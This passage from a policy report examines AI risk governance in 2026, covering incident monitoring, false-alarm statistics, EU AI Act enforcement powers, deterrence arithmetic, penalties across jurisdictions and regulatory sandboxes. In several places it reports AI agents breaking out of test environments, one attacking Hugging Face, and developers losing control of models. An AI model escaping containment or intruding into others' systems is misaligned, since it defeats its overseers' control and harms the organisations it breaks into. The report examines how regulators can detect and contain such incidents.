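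The plan lists 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the national standard for generative AI. This suggests that the benchmark will mostly measure familiar chatbot faults. None of its six headings is about dangerous capabilities such as making weapons. The benchmark could still provide useful warnings if the centre tests every major model regularly and publishes the trend in results. But the stated purpose is to help industry comply with rules, and companies that help write the tests will know what to train for.

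### Counting incidents in the news

The OECD's monitor draws on news stories about AI, so it doesn't need developers' cooperation. Software classifies the stories and groups those about the same event. According to the World Internet Conference, the monitor recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The monthly rate in 2026 was therefore about 50% higher than in 2025.

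Harm may not have grown by 50%, because the number of records depends both on how many events happen and on what share of them journalists report and the software recognises. If 10,000 events happened in each of 2024 and 2025, and that share rose from 27% to 46%, the records would rise from 2,700 to 4,600 with no extra harm. The share may well have risen, since AI has become a much bigger news story. Each record also counts once, whether it describes a death or a hazard that hurt nobody.

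Reported totals depend on counting methods as well as on the number of events. The World Internet Conference's 2025 report, which also used data from the OECD monitor, put the 2024 total at over 7,900, a nearly twentyfold rise since 2019. The 2026 report's figure for 2024 is about a third of that. The two reports may be counting different things, but the gap between their 2024 figures is larger than the increase from 2024 to 2025.

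The monitor is more useful for spotting new kinds of events than for measuring how common they are. If newspapers in several countries describe the same new fraud within a week, officials have a reason to investigate, even if nobody knows how many cases there have been.

### False alarms

Suppose that 1% of models are dangerous. A test catches 90% of the dangerous ones, but it also flags 10% of the safe ones. If a government tests 1,000 models, it can expect these results:

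| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Safe | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is

9 / (9 + 99) ≈ 8%

The test classifies 90% of models correctly, but 92% of its alarms are false because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones.

A law that automatically banned every flagged model would block 11 safe models for each dangerous one, and one dangerous model would still get through. These errors could be acceptable for a two-week hold if the danger were a pandemic, but they would be very hard to defend in a permanent ban. Frequent false alarms also teach people to ignore warnings. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites research on this "cry wolf" effect in flood warnings.

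A second test helps a lot if it is just as accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first test's. It would flag about 8 of the 9 dangerous models and 10 of the 99 safe ones. A model that both tests flag has a 45% chance of being dangerous, which is easily enough to justify keeping it off the market if the danger is severe. A third test would raise the chance to 88%. But each test also clears some dangerous models, and after three rounds nearly 3 of the original 10 would have been cleared.

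The two tests' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If the first test flags ordinary security work as hacking, a similar test will probably do the same, and both may miss abilities that a model hides. The second test should therefore use a different method, such as having experts work with the model after an automated test flags it.

Testing fewer harmless models also helps. If a compute trigger filtered out most of them beforehand, so that 20% of the models tested were dangerous, 69% of the models flagged by a single test would be dangerous. A reasonable rule would start a short automatic hold after the first flag and allow a longer ban only after the second test.

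### What 24 countries have in place

The World Internet Conference's 2026 study is one of the few attempts to compare how well countries have prepared. It covers 13 high-income countries, 8 upper-middle-income countries and 3 poorer ones. The researchers assessed each country on 22 indicators, using laws, official announcements and other public documents up to 31 August 2026. They placed each result in one of five tiers and counted the top two as "relatively stable arrangements".

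| Area | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Responding to incidents | About 40% |
| Notifying other countries, sharing cases and joint exercises | Under 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Controlling deployment | About a fifth |

On these figures, many more governments can notice a danger than can stop it, though part of the difference comes from the scoring. To reach the top two tiers for controlling deployment, a country's authorities must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, so a country with strong powers it has never needed to use cannot qualify. It is easier to score well on monitoring, which requires only an official body responsible for AI risks, a risk report and a published warning.

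Reliance on public documents creates another bias. The researchers recorded "No" whenever they found no evidence of an arrangement, though they acknowledge that it might still exist. Governments often keep emergency plans secret, so a well-prepared country could score badly. The study also excludes general cybersecurity rules that don't mention AI, which a country might rely on in an emergency.

The scores also do not measure whether a system would work. A country can reach the second-highest tier for incident response with a plan, a coordination procedure and one exercise since 2024, even if the exercise went badly. Because the sample has only 24 countries, reclassifying one changes a percentage by about four points. The researchers chose countries partly for the availability of public information, so the results do not represent the whole world.

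The programme's three leaders come from Renmin University of China, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the University of Cambridge. All the members of the writing group work for the conference itself or for Chinese institutions. Contributors include staff of the AI developers Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, as well as foreign academics and safety researchers. The authors were therefore partly assessing their own government. They published their criteria in detail, so others can check the results, and did not give any country an overall score or rank.

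### Emergency plans and powers

China has adapted an existing emergency system to AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recounts that President Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI in April 2025. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response, and rebuilding. Officials already use these phases for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents, and TC260 has adopted the same structure for AI. This saves time because people know their roles. But unlike a flood, which stays in one river basin, a model may run on computers in several provinces or abroad, so a plan organised by place needs a way to reach whoever controls the model.

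Britain's planning shows the danger of preparing for only the most likely disasters. An influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for diseases that people without symptoms can spread, such as COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the assessment behind the register leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 per year. A new kind of AI accident could easily be left out for both reasons. In 2026, however, Britain also assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities, which is a better approach for risks that nobody can rank.

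In their pilot, Mengesha and colleagues found that getting institutions to act and working with other countries were useful under nearly every strategy they tried. If this holds up in a larger study, governments could prepare both without first agreeing on which AI disaster is most likely. The main exception was a strategy that counted only actions able to stop a crisis outright, where containing a model already in use ranked highest.

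Containment requires legal power as well as a plan. The EU's AI Office can have a model restricted or withdrawn, while California's SB 53 requires reports to the state but doesn't let it shut anything down. The US export control directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took effect within hours, but it was crude because Anthropic could comply only by cutting off every user.

A prepared plan would include smaller steps to try before a full shutdown, such as handing control to a human or reducing the system's functions. The World Internet Conference recommends keeping both options available. If criminals were using a model to attack power companies, an official might first order the developer to disable the model's hacking skills or internet access, and order a shutdown only if that failed.

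Shutting down an AI model can itself cause an emergency. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, found in 2025 that generative AI depends on a small number of suppliers with few alternatives. If several banks ran essential services on one model, switching it off would disrupt all of them at once. A shutdown plan therefore has to specify which users need a substitute and how officials will decide when it is safe to restart the model.

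### Warning other countries

A duty to notify obliges one government to tell others about a danger, usually by a deadline. The International Health Regulations, for example, require a country to assess a suspicious outbreak within 48 hours, and to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of concluding that it may be an international emergency. None of the main international arrangements on AI imposes a comparable duty.

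| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it provides | Duty to notify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | State evaluation institutes | Joint tests and agreed testing practices | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 founding signatories | Cooperation on beneficial, safe and fair AI | None among its announced aims |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | 6 countries and 10 companies | A promise to share alerts about serious incidents | No binding duty or deadline |
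| UN Secretary-General's proposal, 23 November 2026 | Addressed to all countries | A global framework within a year, with independent oversight | Not yet, since it is only a proposal |

The network of institutes, which includes AISI and CAISI, has jointly tested AI agents and published shared views on automated testing. This work makes one country's warning easier for another to interpret, but it does not require anyone to send one.

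At the July conference in Shanghai where countries signed the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, the chair's statement called for early warning, emergency response and international crisis-management mechanisms. It left the details for later negotiation.

The Paris Call comes closest to a duty to warn. Its signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). An alert about a Google model would therefore have to come from somebody other than Google. António Guterres's proposal could cover every country, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), but governments have yet to negotiate its contents.

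Binding reporting duties exist within the EU. A company's mandatory report to the AI Office reaches one regulator for the whole EU. Once the rules on high-risk systems apply, national authorities will also have to tell the Commission immediately about serious incidents involving these systems. Neither duty requires anyone to warn a government outside the EU.

A wider duty to warn would have to specify which events count, who receives the warning and how quickly. It would also have to protect details that could help attackers, or governments would hesitate to share them. Governments could test these arrangements in joint exercises before a crisis, as the World Health Organization did for disease outbreaks with Exercise Polaris II in April 2026. For AI, the hardest step would probably be getting the evidence to a government in the first place, because it usually appears first inside a company.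 Unless national law requires the company to report near misses, its government may have nothing to pass on.

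## Enforcement when a bottom line is crossed

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, sets out the best-known approach to getting a company to stop breaking the rules. It arranges a regulator's options in a pyramid. The regulator spends most of its time at the base, asking for information and persuading companies to comply. If a company resists, the regulator moves up through inspections, orders to correct the problem, fines and restrictions on the product. At the top, as a last resort, it removes the product from the market. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

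Asking a company to fix a violation before imposing harsher penalties saves both sides money, because many companies break rules by mistake and will put things right. A regulator that began with its harshest penalty would also give companies a reason to hide their problems.

Milder enforcement steps work best when companies believe the regulator would, as a last resort, bar them from the market. Suppose an order would cost a company €50 million to carry out, and losing the market would cost it €1 billion. The company saves money by obeying if it thinks refusal carries more than a 5% chance of losing the market. If it is sure the regulator would never bar it, it risks only a fine, and may choose to pay that instead of obeying.

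A threat to withdraw a widely used model can be hard to believe, because withdrawal would also hurt the customers who depend on it. Threats of more limited withdrawals are more credible. In March 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check.

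Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that escalating enforcement one step at a time works poorly when the next violation could be a catastrophe, and that a regulator may then have to start with severe measures. A regulator enforcing a bottom line therefore needs the legal power to skip the milder steps.

### The EU's powers, step by step

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had a power for each level of the pyramid:

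| Step | Provision of the AI Act | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Article 91 | Demand documents and information |
| Inspection | Article 92 | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to test it |
| Order to correct | Article 93 | Require the company to comply or add safeguards |
| Fine | Article 101 | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
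| Restriction | Article 93 | Limit the model's availability in the EU |
| Withdrawal or recall | Article 93 | Have the model taken off the market, or also taken out of use |

The Act does not require the Commission to fine a company before restricting its model.

#### Requests and inspections

A company must answer a formal request from the European Commission. If it doesn't, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to a fine, even if the model is harmless.

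The Commission has used a similar two-step approach under another law, the Digital Services Act. On 14 March 2024, it asked Microsoft about the risks of generative AI in the Bing search engine. On 17 May, it followed up with a legally binding request and gave the company ten days to answer (European Commission, *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act*, 2024).

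The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for inspections. Officials can ask for the same access as the developer's employees, including access to the source code, the model's weights and the computers that host it. They can also make the developer switch off any logging of their activity, so that the developer cannot train its model on the tests.

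CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, objected to the draft of this regulation in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), calling for stronger rights of defence and better protection for model security. The security concern is reasonable, since each additional person with access to a model's weights creates another possible route for theft. The final text requires outside experts to maintain security protocols throughout their appointment and lets the Commission dismiss those who fail to protect confidential information.

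#### Orders and fines

Before ordering any measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page has a gap, however. It lets the Commission order a company to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but it omits Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission must evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern" before it can order safeguards against a systemic risk. It can still fine a company for breaching Article 55, but a fine does not by itself make the model safer.

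The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the Act's rules, mishandling a request for information, failing to carry out a measure, and refusing access for an evaluation. A fine applies only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so even a start-up with no sales could face a substantial fine.

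The maximum fine is the same for answering a letter incompletely as for ignoring an order to recall a dangerous model. The actual fine must reflect how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, but even the 3% maximum may be too little to make a very rich company obey a recall.

The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine. The Commission has five years from the violation to impose a fine. Each new step in its investigation restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court.

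These safeguards protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but they slow enforcement. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, a period in which an AI developer may replace its model several times.

#### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

In urgent cases, Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission take interim measures before formal proceedings begin, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding, meaning that the company appears on first examination to have broken the Act. The measures can include keeping a model off the market.

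This looks like a power to stop a release, which Article 93 does not clearly provide, so a company might challenge it in court. The Act authorises the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for its proceedings, and a judge might think that blocking a model goes beyond this.

Removing a model from the market can also leave the problem unsolved. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a provider can say it has shut down one model and is using another. He suggests that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until the company has fixed its safety problems (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). This would be more useful than a recall for a model that has broken out of a test, because the model may have no users outside the company.

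### The first months of enforcement

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission confirmed the number on 1 September but did not name the companies. The requests may precede a formal investigation, but they do not mean that the Commission suspects a particular company of breaking the law (AFP, 2026, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*).

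Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, told Euractiv that officials' safety questions included how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models and how much access outside evaluators get. Officials also asked what companies do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. In October, she added that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

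The rest concerned copyright and training data. The Commission wrote to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored its informal questions. The list of recipients was probably so long because many developers had published little or nothing about their data. Far fewer companies were probably questioned about severe risks, since only a few develop the most advanced models.

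Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office had been very cooperative before August, but that the Office assumed in its questions that companies had used the year of grace to prepare. They should already have worked out whether their models pose systemic risk, written their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the code or found another way to comply. The Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55.

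The Commission did not start with the companies behind the summer's incidents. Virkkunen said some providers received no request because officials were already in close contact with them. OpenAI and Anthropic received formal requests only after their voluntary documents proved inadequate. This follows the pyramid closely, but it is a slow response to companies whose models had already broken into other organisations' systems.

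On 11 September, a journalist asked the European Commission about OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not previously mentioned recalls publicly in connection with specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

The statement reminded companies of the measures at the top of the enforcement pyramid, but the Commission has yet to show that it would use them. By early December, it had announced no fine or recall under these powers. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Soares, argues that requests for information are a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

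### Penalties in Europe, the United States and China

| Rules | Who enforces them | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU, prohibited practices | Mostly national authorities | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Attorney general, in court | $1 million per violation |
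| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Attorney general, in court | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious violations |

California can fine a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes certain false statements, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. Fining developers for breaking their own frameworks could discourage ambitious promises, because a company that promises little has less to violate. New York's legislature originally passed much higher penalties, of $10 million and $30 million, but the state reduced them before the law took effect.

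The Chinese fine is small for a large company, but the authorities can also order a company to suspend its service, and they have shown that they will use severe measures. In July 2021, the Cyberspace Administration ordered app stores to remove DiDi, China's largest ride-hailing service, while it investigated the company's data security. A year later it fined DiDi about 8 billion yuan under several laws, including a privacy law with a much higher maximum fine. A Chinese AI company therefore has good reason to take even an informal warning seriously.

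China stepped up enforcement of its AI rules in 2026, which China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes to labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors. Since September 2025, Chinese services have had to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video with labels that people can see and hidden data that software can read. Labels can help prevent fraud and false rumours, but they don't stop a company from offering a model that helps to make a weapon.

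Labelling cases therefore concern content rules rather than severe risk. They show that Chinese regulators can quickly find and correct a visible fault in a consumer app, since an official only has to open the app to see it. They provide little evidence about how regulators would deal with a dangerous capability that a developer had not tested for or had kept secret.

### Enforcement through private claims

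Victims can also enforce the rules by suing. A regulator with a few dozen staff cannot follow every chatbot conversation, but a person harmed by a wrong answer often knows about it immediately.

A company's legal risk from such claims depends on what the victim must prove. Under strict liability, the victim need only prove that a defective product caused the harm. Under fault liability, the victim must also prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when the company holds the evidence.

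The Hangzhou Internet Court chose fault liability in a case that became public in January 2026. A chatbot had given a user false information about a university campus and, when he objected, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court held that the promise did not bind the company, because an AI system cannot make legal commitments on its own behalf or its provider's. It also treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, and found that the company had taken reasonable care by warning users about errors and using standard methods to reduce them.

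This protects developers from paying for every mistake, which would ruin a developer whose chatbot answers millions of questions a day. It also means a victim may get no compensation even when the answer was plainly wrong. The ruling came from a single local court, and Chinese judges now also have the Supreme People's Court's September 2026 opinion on AI liability.

The EU is moving towards strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that a manufacturer can still argue that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether, when a model escapes, it should be enough for an AI company to say that it did not want this to happen, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it. The second approach would give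 companies a much stronger reason to secure their tests.

### Whether the penalties deter

The EU insists that its law is powerful enough because companies face massive fines or even bans, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). The economist Gary Becker's standard model of deterrence, from 1968, provides a way to check this. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

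p × F > g

where p is the chance that the regulator detects and punishes the violation, F is the fine and g is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum EU fine is €600 million. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected fine is €60 million, about one day's sales. Suppose that skipping some safety tests would let the company release a model two weeks early and earn an extra €200 million. The fine would deter it only if the chance of detection were above one in three. If the gain were more than €600 million, the fine would not deter it even if detection were certain.

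California's maximum fine of $1 million gives an expected cost of $100,000 at the same chance of detection. Even 50 violations, each fined the maximum, would raise this to only $5 million. A company of this size would have little financial reason to obey SB 53 if the fine were the only consequence. But a public lawsuit by the attorney general would also damage its reputation and might help victims bring their own claims.

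Losing the market can matter more than the fine. If w is the chance that a detected violation leads to withdrawal, and L is the profit the company would lose, the condition becomes

p × (F + w × L) > g

Suppose a six-month withdrawal from the EU would cost the company €1 billion in profit. If the Commission withdrew the model in every detected case, the expected cost of a violation would rise from €60 million to €160 million. If it did so in only one case in ten, the expected cost would rise to €70 million. The power to withdraw models adds little deterrence if companies think the Commission will almost never use it. The sudden withdrawal of Fable 5 in the United States in June, though under a different law, probably made the risk of withdrawal more believable to developers everywhere.

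These EU figures use the maximum fine, but the Commission must keep its fines proportionate. If it usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, the expected fine would fall to €6 million.

The formula also assumes the company decides to break a rule. OpenAI did not choose to attack Hugging Face, and no fine can deter an event nobody intended, but the threat of a fine can persuade a company to spend more on preventing accidents, for example by running its monitoring software on every test. A regulator should punish missing safeguards and false reports when it finds them, because a fine after a catastrophe would come too late.

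### Staff and independence

Legislators set the maximum fine, but the chance of detecting a violation depends largely on the regulator. In a reply to a member of the European Parliament before the new powers took effect, Virkkunen said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The safety unit figure is slightly higher than the 36 people Stan counted in the evaluation unit. The two figures may cover different people, because Pisonero Hernández does not explain what each of the 40 does in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

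Either way, there is little more than one person for each company that received a request in August. Pour Demain, a think tank, considers the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The shortage may be worse in the member states. 高, citing a briefing by the European Parliament's think tank, reports that by March 2026 only 8 of the 27 had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact for supervising AI. The deadline was August 2025. More countries may have done so since.

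The AI Office enforces the EU's red lines only when the same company provides both the system and the underlying model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities are responsible for most other systems (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). If a small company uses someone else's model to build an app that undresses people in photographs, a national authority has to stop it. The 7% fine will do little to deter the company in a country where no authority has the staff to investigate.

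Regulators also depend on what companies tell them. The Commission can fine a company for a false answer, but it first has to discover the falsehood, which whistleblowers and its own tests can help it do. An official's attempt to break out of a company's test environment is much stronger evidence of how secure that environment is than the company's written reply.

Political pressure could weaken enforcement even if the AI Office has excellent staff. The office is part of the European Commission, which also promotes European AI and negotiates trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. After the Commission fined X that December, the US government barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services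 Act. The Commission imposed the fine despite the tariff threat, so pressure does not always succeed. But recalling a leading American model would be a much larger step. Brando Benifei says the AI Office needs political backing as well as money and expertise.

Chinese regulators are no more independent, since they answer to a government that wants its AI companies to catch up with American ones. In the United States, state attorneys general are independent of the federal government, but most are elected and may prefer cases that attract attention.

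### How a small regulator can be effective

A regulator can draw on experts outside its own staff. The AI Office can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models. Cornelißen notes that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Commission can also keep a list of approved outside evaluators and appoint one without a new selection procedure.

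Independence is harder to guarantee for these evaluators. The Commission must consider any contracts they have had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months, along with shared ownership or staff. Organisations such as METR, which already works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, know the models unusually well but have the kind of ties the Commission must consider. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude them, so officials will have to decide how much independence to give up for expertise.

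Regulators can fill staffing gaps faster through secondment, borrowing staff from another employer for a fixed period, than through permanent recruitment. National cybersecurity agencies and universities are suitable sources. AI companies have the most relevant experts, but someone who expects to return to OpenAI should not help decide whether to fine it.

Targeted requests also let a small staff oversee more companies, because the companies have to do most of the work. The Office could ask all 30 companies for the same few documents, compare the replies and investigate only the replies that look wrong.

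Fully investigating some companies at random would add deterrence. If the Office investigated 5 of 30 companies a year and always found any violation, a company that broke the rules would have a one in six chance of being caught each year. For the company with €20 billion in turnover, the expected fine would be up to €100 million, compared with €60 million in the earlier example. In practice, the Office should investigate the developers of the most dangerous models more often.

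Five investigations, with about seven people on each, would occupy the whole evaluation unit. That capacity might be enough in a quiet year, but in the summer of 2026, incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta came to light within a few months of one another. A unit of this size could not have investigated them all thoroughly while continuing its routine supervision.

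## Leaving room for development

Information requests, inspections and recalls protect the public, but they take time and money that companies could spend on new products. A government that promises not to block development may mean that following the rules will be cheap, that approval will be quick, or that companies will be free to try things nobody yet understands.

Low costs, quick decisions and openness to new methods can conflict. A fixed checklist is cheap to follow and quick to check, but a company may fail because its new safety method is not on the list. California's SB 53 lets large developers choose their own tests without waiting for permission, but writing and defending a safety framework costs more than filling in a form. A licensing authority with ten days to decide would be fast, but if applicants had to prove that their products were safe, it would probably turn down anything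 unfamiliar.

### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a product for a limited time under relaxed or adapted rules while officials supervise. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) traces the idea to British financial regulation in 2016. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up or join a sandbox, and China's Framework 3.0 calls for flexible, dynamic and controllable sandboxes.

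The word "sandbox" can mislead, because programmers also use it for a closed test environment, like the one OpenAI's agents broke out of. A regulatory sandbox changes a company's legal position but does not by itself contain a model, so officials have to make technical isolation a condition of entry. China has no national standard for this yet, as Yang Jinhui (2026) points out in *打破AI沙盒监管的区域壁垒*, a commentary for the state newspaper Economic Daily.

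Yang also describes how much Chinese sandboxes differ from city to city. Guangzhou's is the furthest from the EU model:

| Stage | EU | Guangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The company applies and gets an answer within three months | Automatic for one-person companies |
| Supervision | Tests follow an agreed plan, and the authority can suspend them | Usually one year, with no routine visits |
| Liability | The company pays for harm to others but avoids fines if it follows the plan and official guidance in good faith | No penalty for a first violation |
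| Exit | A report that other authorities must take into account | No guarantee that other provinces will accept the result |

Beijing's Yizhuang district takes an approach closer to the EU's. The district checks a company's credit record and technology, asks for a pilot plan and supervises the whole test.

Selective entry lets officials give each company proper attention, but few companies get in. In August 2025, Spain had the only working AI sandbox in the EU, and it began with 12 high-risk systems. Marcelin reports that 16 member states had not announced any plans at that time. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) questions whether authorities have the capacity to run sandboxes and can coordinate them, and whether companies will want to join.

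Guangzhou's scheme avoids the queue and costs a small business almost nothing. But officials visit only after a complaint, as part of a special inspection or to follow up a lead, so they will learn little about the technology. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* counts finding risks early and improving the rules among the main benefits of a sandbox. Guangzhou's scheme will do little of either, so it is in effect a temporary exemption.

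If an EU test reveals a significant risk, the company must reduce it. If no effective fix is possible, the authority can suspend the test or end the company's participation, according to Article 57 as quoted by Blue Note Logic. The company also remains liable for damage to third parties, according to Hannes Snellman's *Measures in support of innovation*. Zhang Guangwei's *欧盟人工智能监管沙盒制度的功能、局限及其启示* (2024) criticises the EU's design for offering no relief from this liability. Such relief would attract more start-ups, but it would shift the losses to people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. A government could instead reduce the financial risk for start-ups by subsidising their insurance.

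Article 5 of the AI Act, which sets the EU's red lines, has no exception for sandboxes, so a company cannot use one to try out social scoring. Guangzhou's tolerance of first violations makes sense for a missing label, but extending it to breaches of the safety bottom line would be dangerous because even a first breach could cause a catastrophe.

Companies care most about what happens when they leave a sandbox. Yang reports that some Chinese provinces recognise each other's results, but a company that has passed in one province may have to start again in another. He wants national rules on entry, operation and exit, and results that are recognised nationwide. Nationwide recognition would save companies money, but unless the national minimum were strict, it would also let them test in the most lenient city and sell to the whole country. Marcelin raises the same concern about companies choosing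 among the EU's national sandboxes.

### Exemptions, grace periods and approved codes

A research exemption protects the freedom to experiment and adds little risk, because most experiments never reach the public. In *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues, 2024), a collection of essays by Chinese law scholars, Han Xuzhi argues that university laboratories should not have to carry out risk assessments designed for products. He would exempt pure research, free open-source models, personal use and military AI from a national AI law, with separate rules for military AI.

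The Hugging Face break-in showed that a test can cause harm before any product exists. A research exemption could therefore depend on what an experiment can access rather than its purpose. A model cut off from the internet would need no paperwork, while one with internet access would need monitoring. Exempting all open-source models is harder to justify, because nobody can take back their weights after release. The EU exempts open-source developers from some documentation requirements, but not if their models pose systemic risk.

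Governments ease requirements for small firms because many compliance costs are the same whatever a company's size. Cheng Ying, another contributor to the Chinese collection, warns that treating all companies equally in law can give large ones a competitive advantage. The EU lets small and medium-sized firms use simplified technical documentation, and in 2026 it extended this to "small mid-caps", which are too large to count as medium-sized but have fewer than 750 staff.

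The extension addresses a real problem, because an exemption based on size can discourage growth. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) examines French labour rules that apply from 50 employees. The share of firms that innovate dropped sharply just below the threshold, apparently because firms saw less reason to innovate if success would push them over it. Using a model of the whole economy, the paper estimates that the rules reduced innovation by about 5%. A higher threshold affects fewer firms, but those near it still have an incentive to stay below it. Size is also a poor basis for exemptions from rules on severe risks, since a small company can release a dangerous model.

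Grace periods give companies time to prepare. South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines, which go up to 30 million won (about $20,000), for at least a year. Companies must already comply, so they have a reason to find out what is unclear and ask officials about it. The drawback is that a careless company can ignore the law during that period without being fined, although the fines are probably too small to deter a large company anyway.

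A company may also want assurance that following an approved code will protect it from punishment. A developer can rely on the EU's code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity. A company gets that presumption by meeting formal European standards, which means it counts as complying unless someone shows otherwise.

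Zhang Linghan would go further and exempt companies that comply with the law from administrative and criminal liability. This would make investment safer but remove a reason to act on dangers the rules had missed. A presumption that a regulator can rebut seems better. It would protect a company that followed the code and had no warning of a problem, but not one that released a model it knew was dangerous.

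### The EU's AI Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, created the largest grace period so far. The European Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start.

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
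| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| A working sandbox in every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Hidden marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI systems for child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | None | 2 December 2026 |

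The duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk, kept their original dates.

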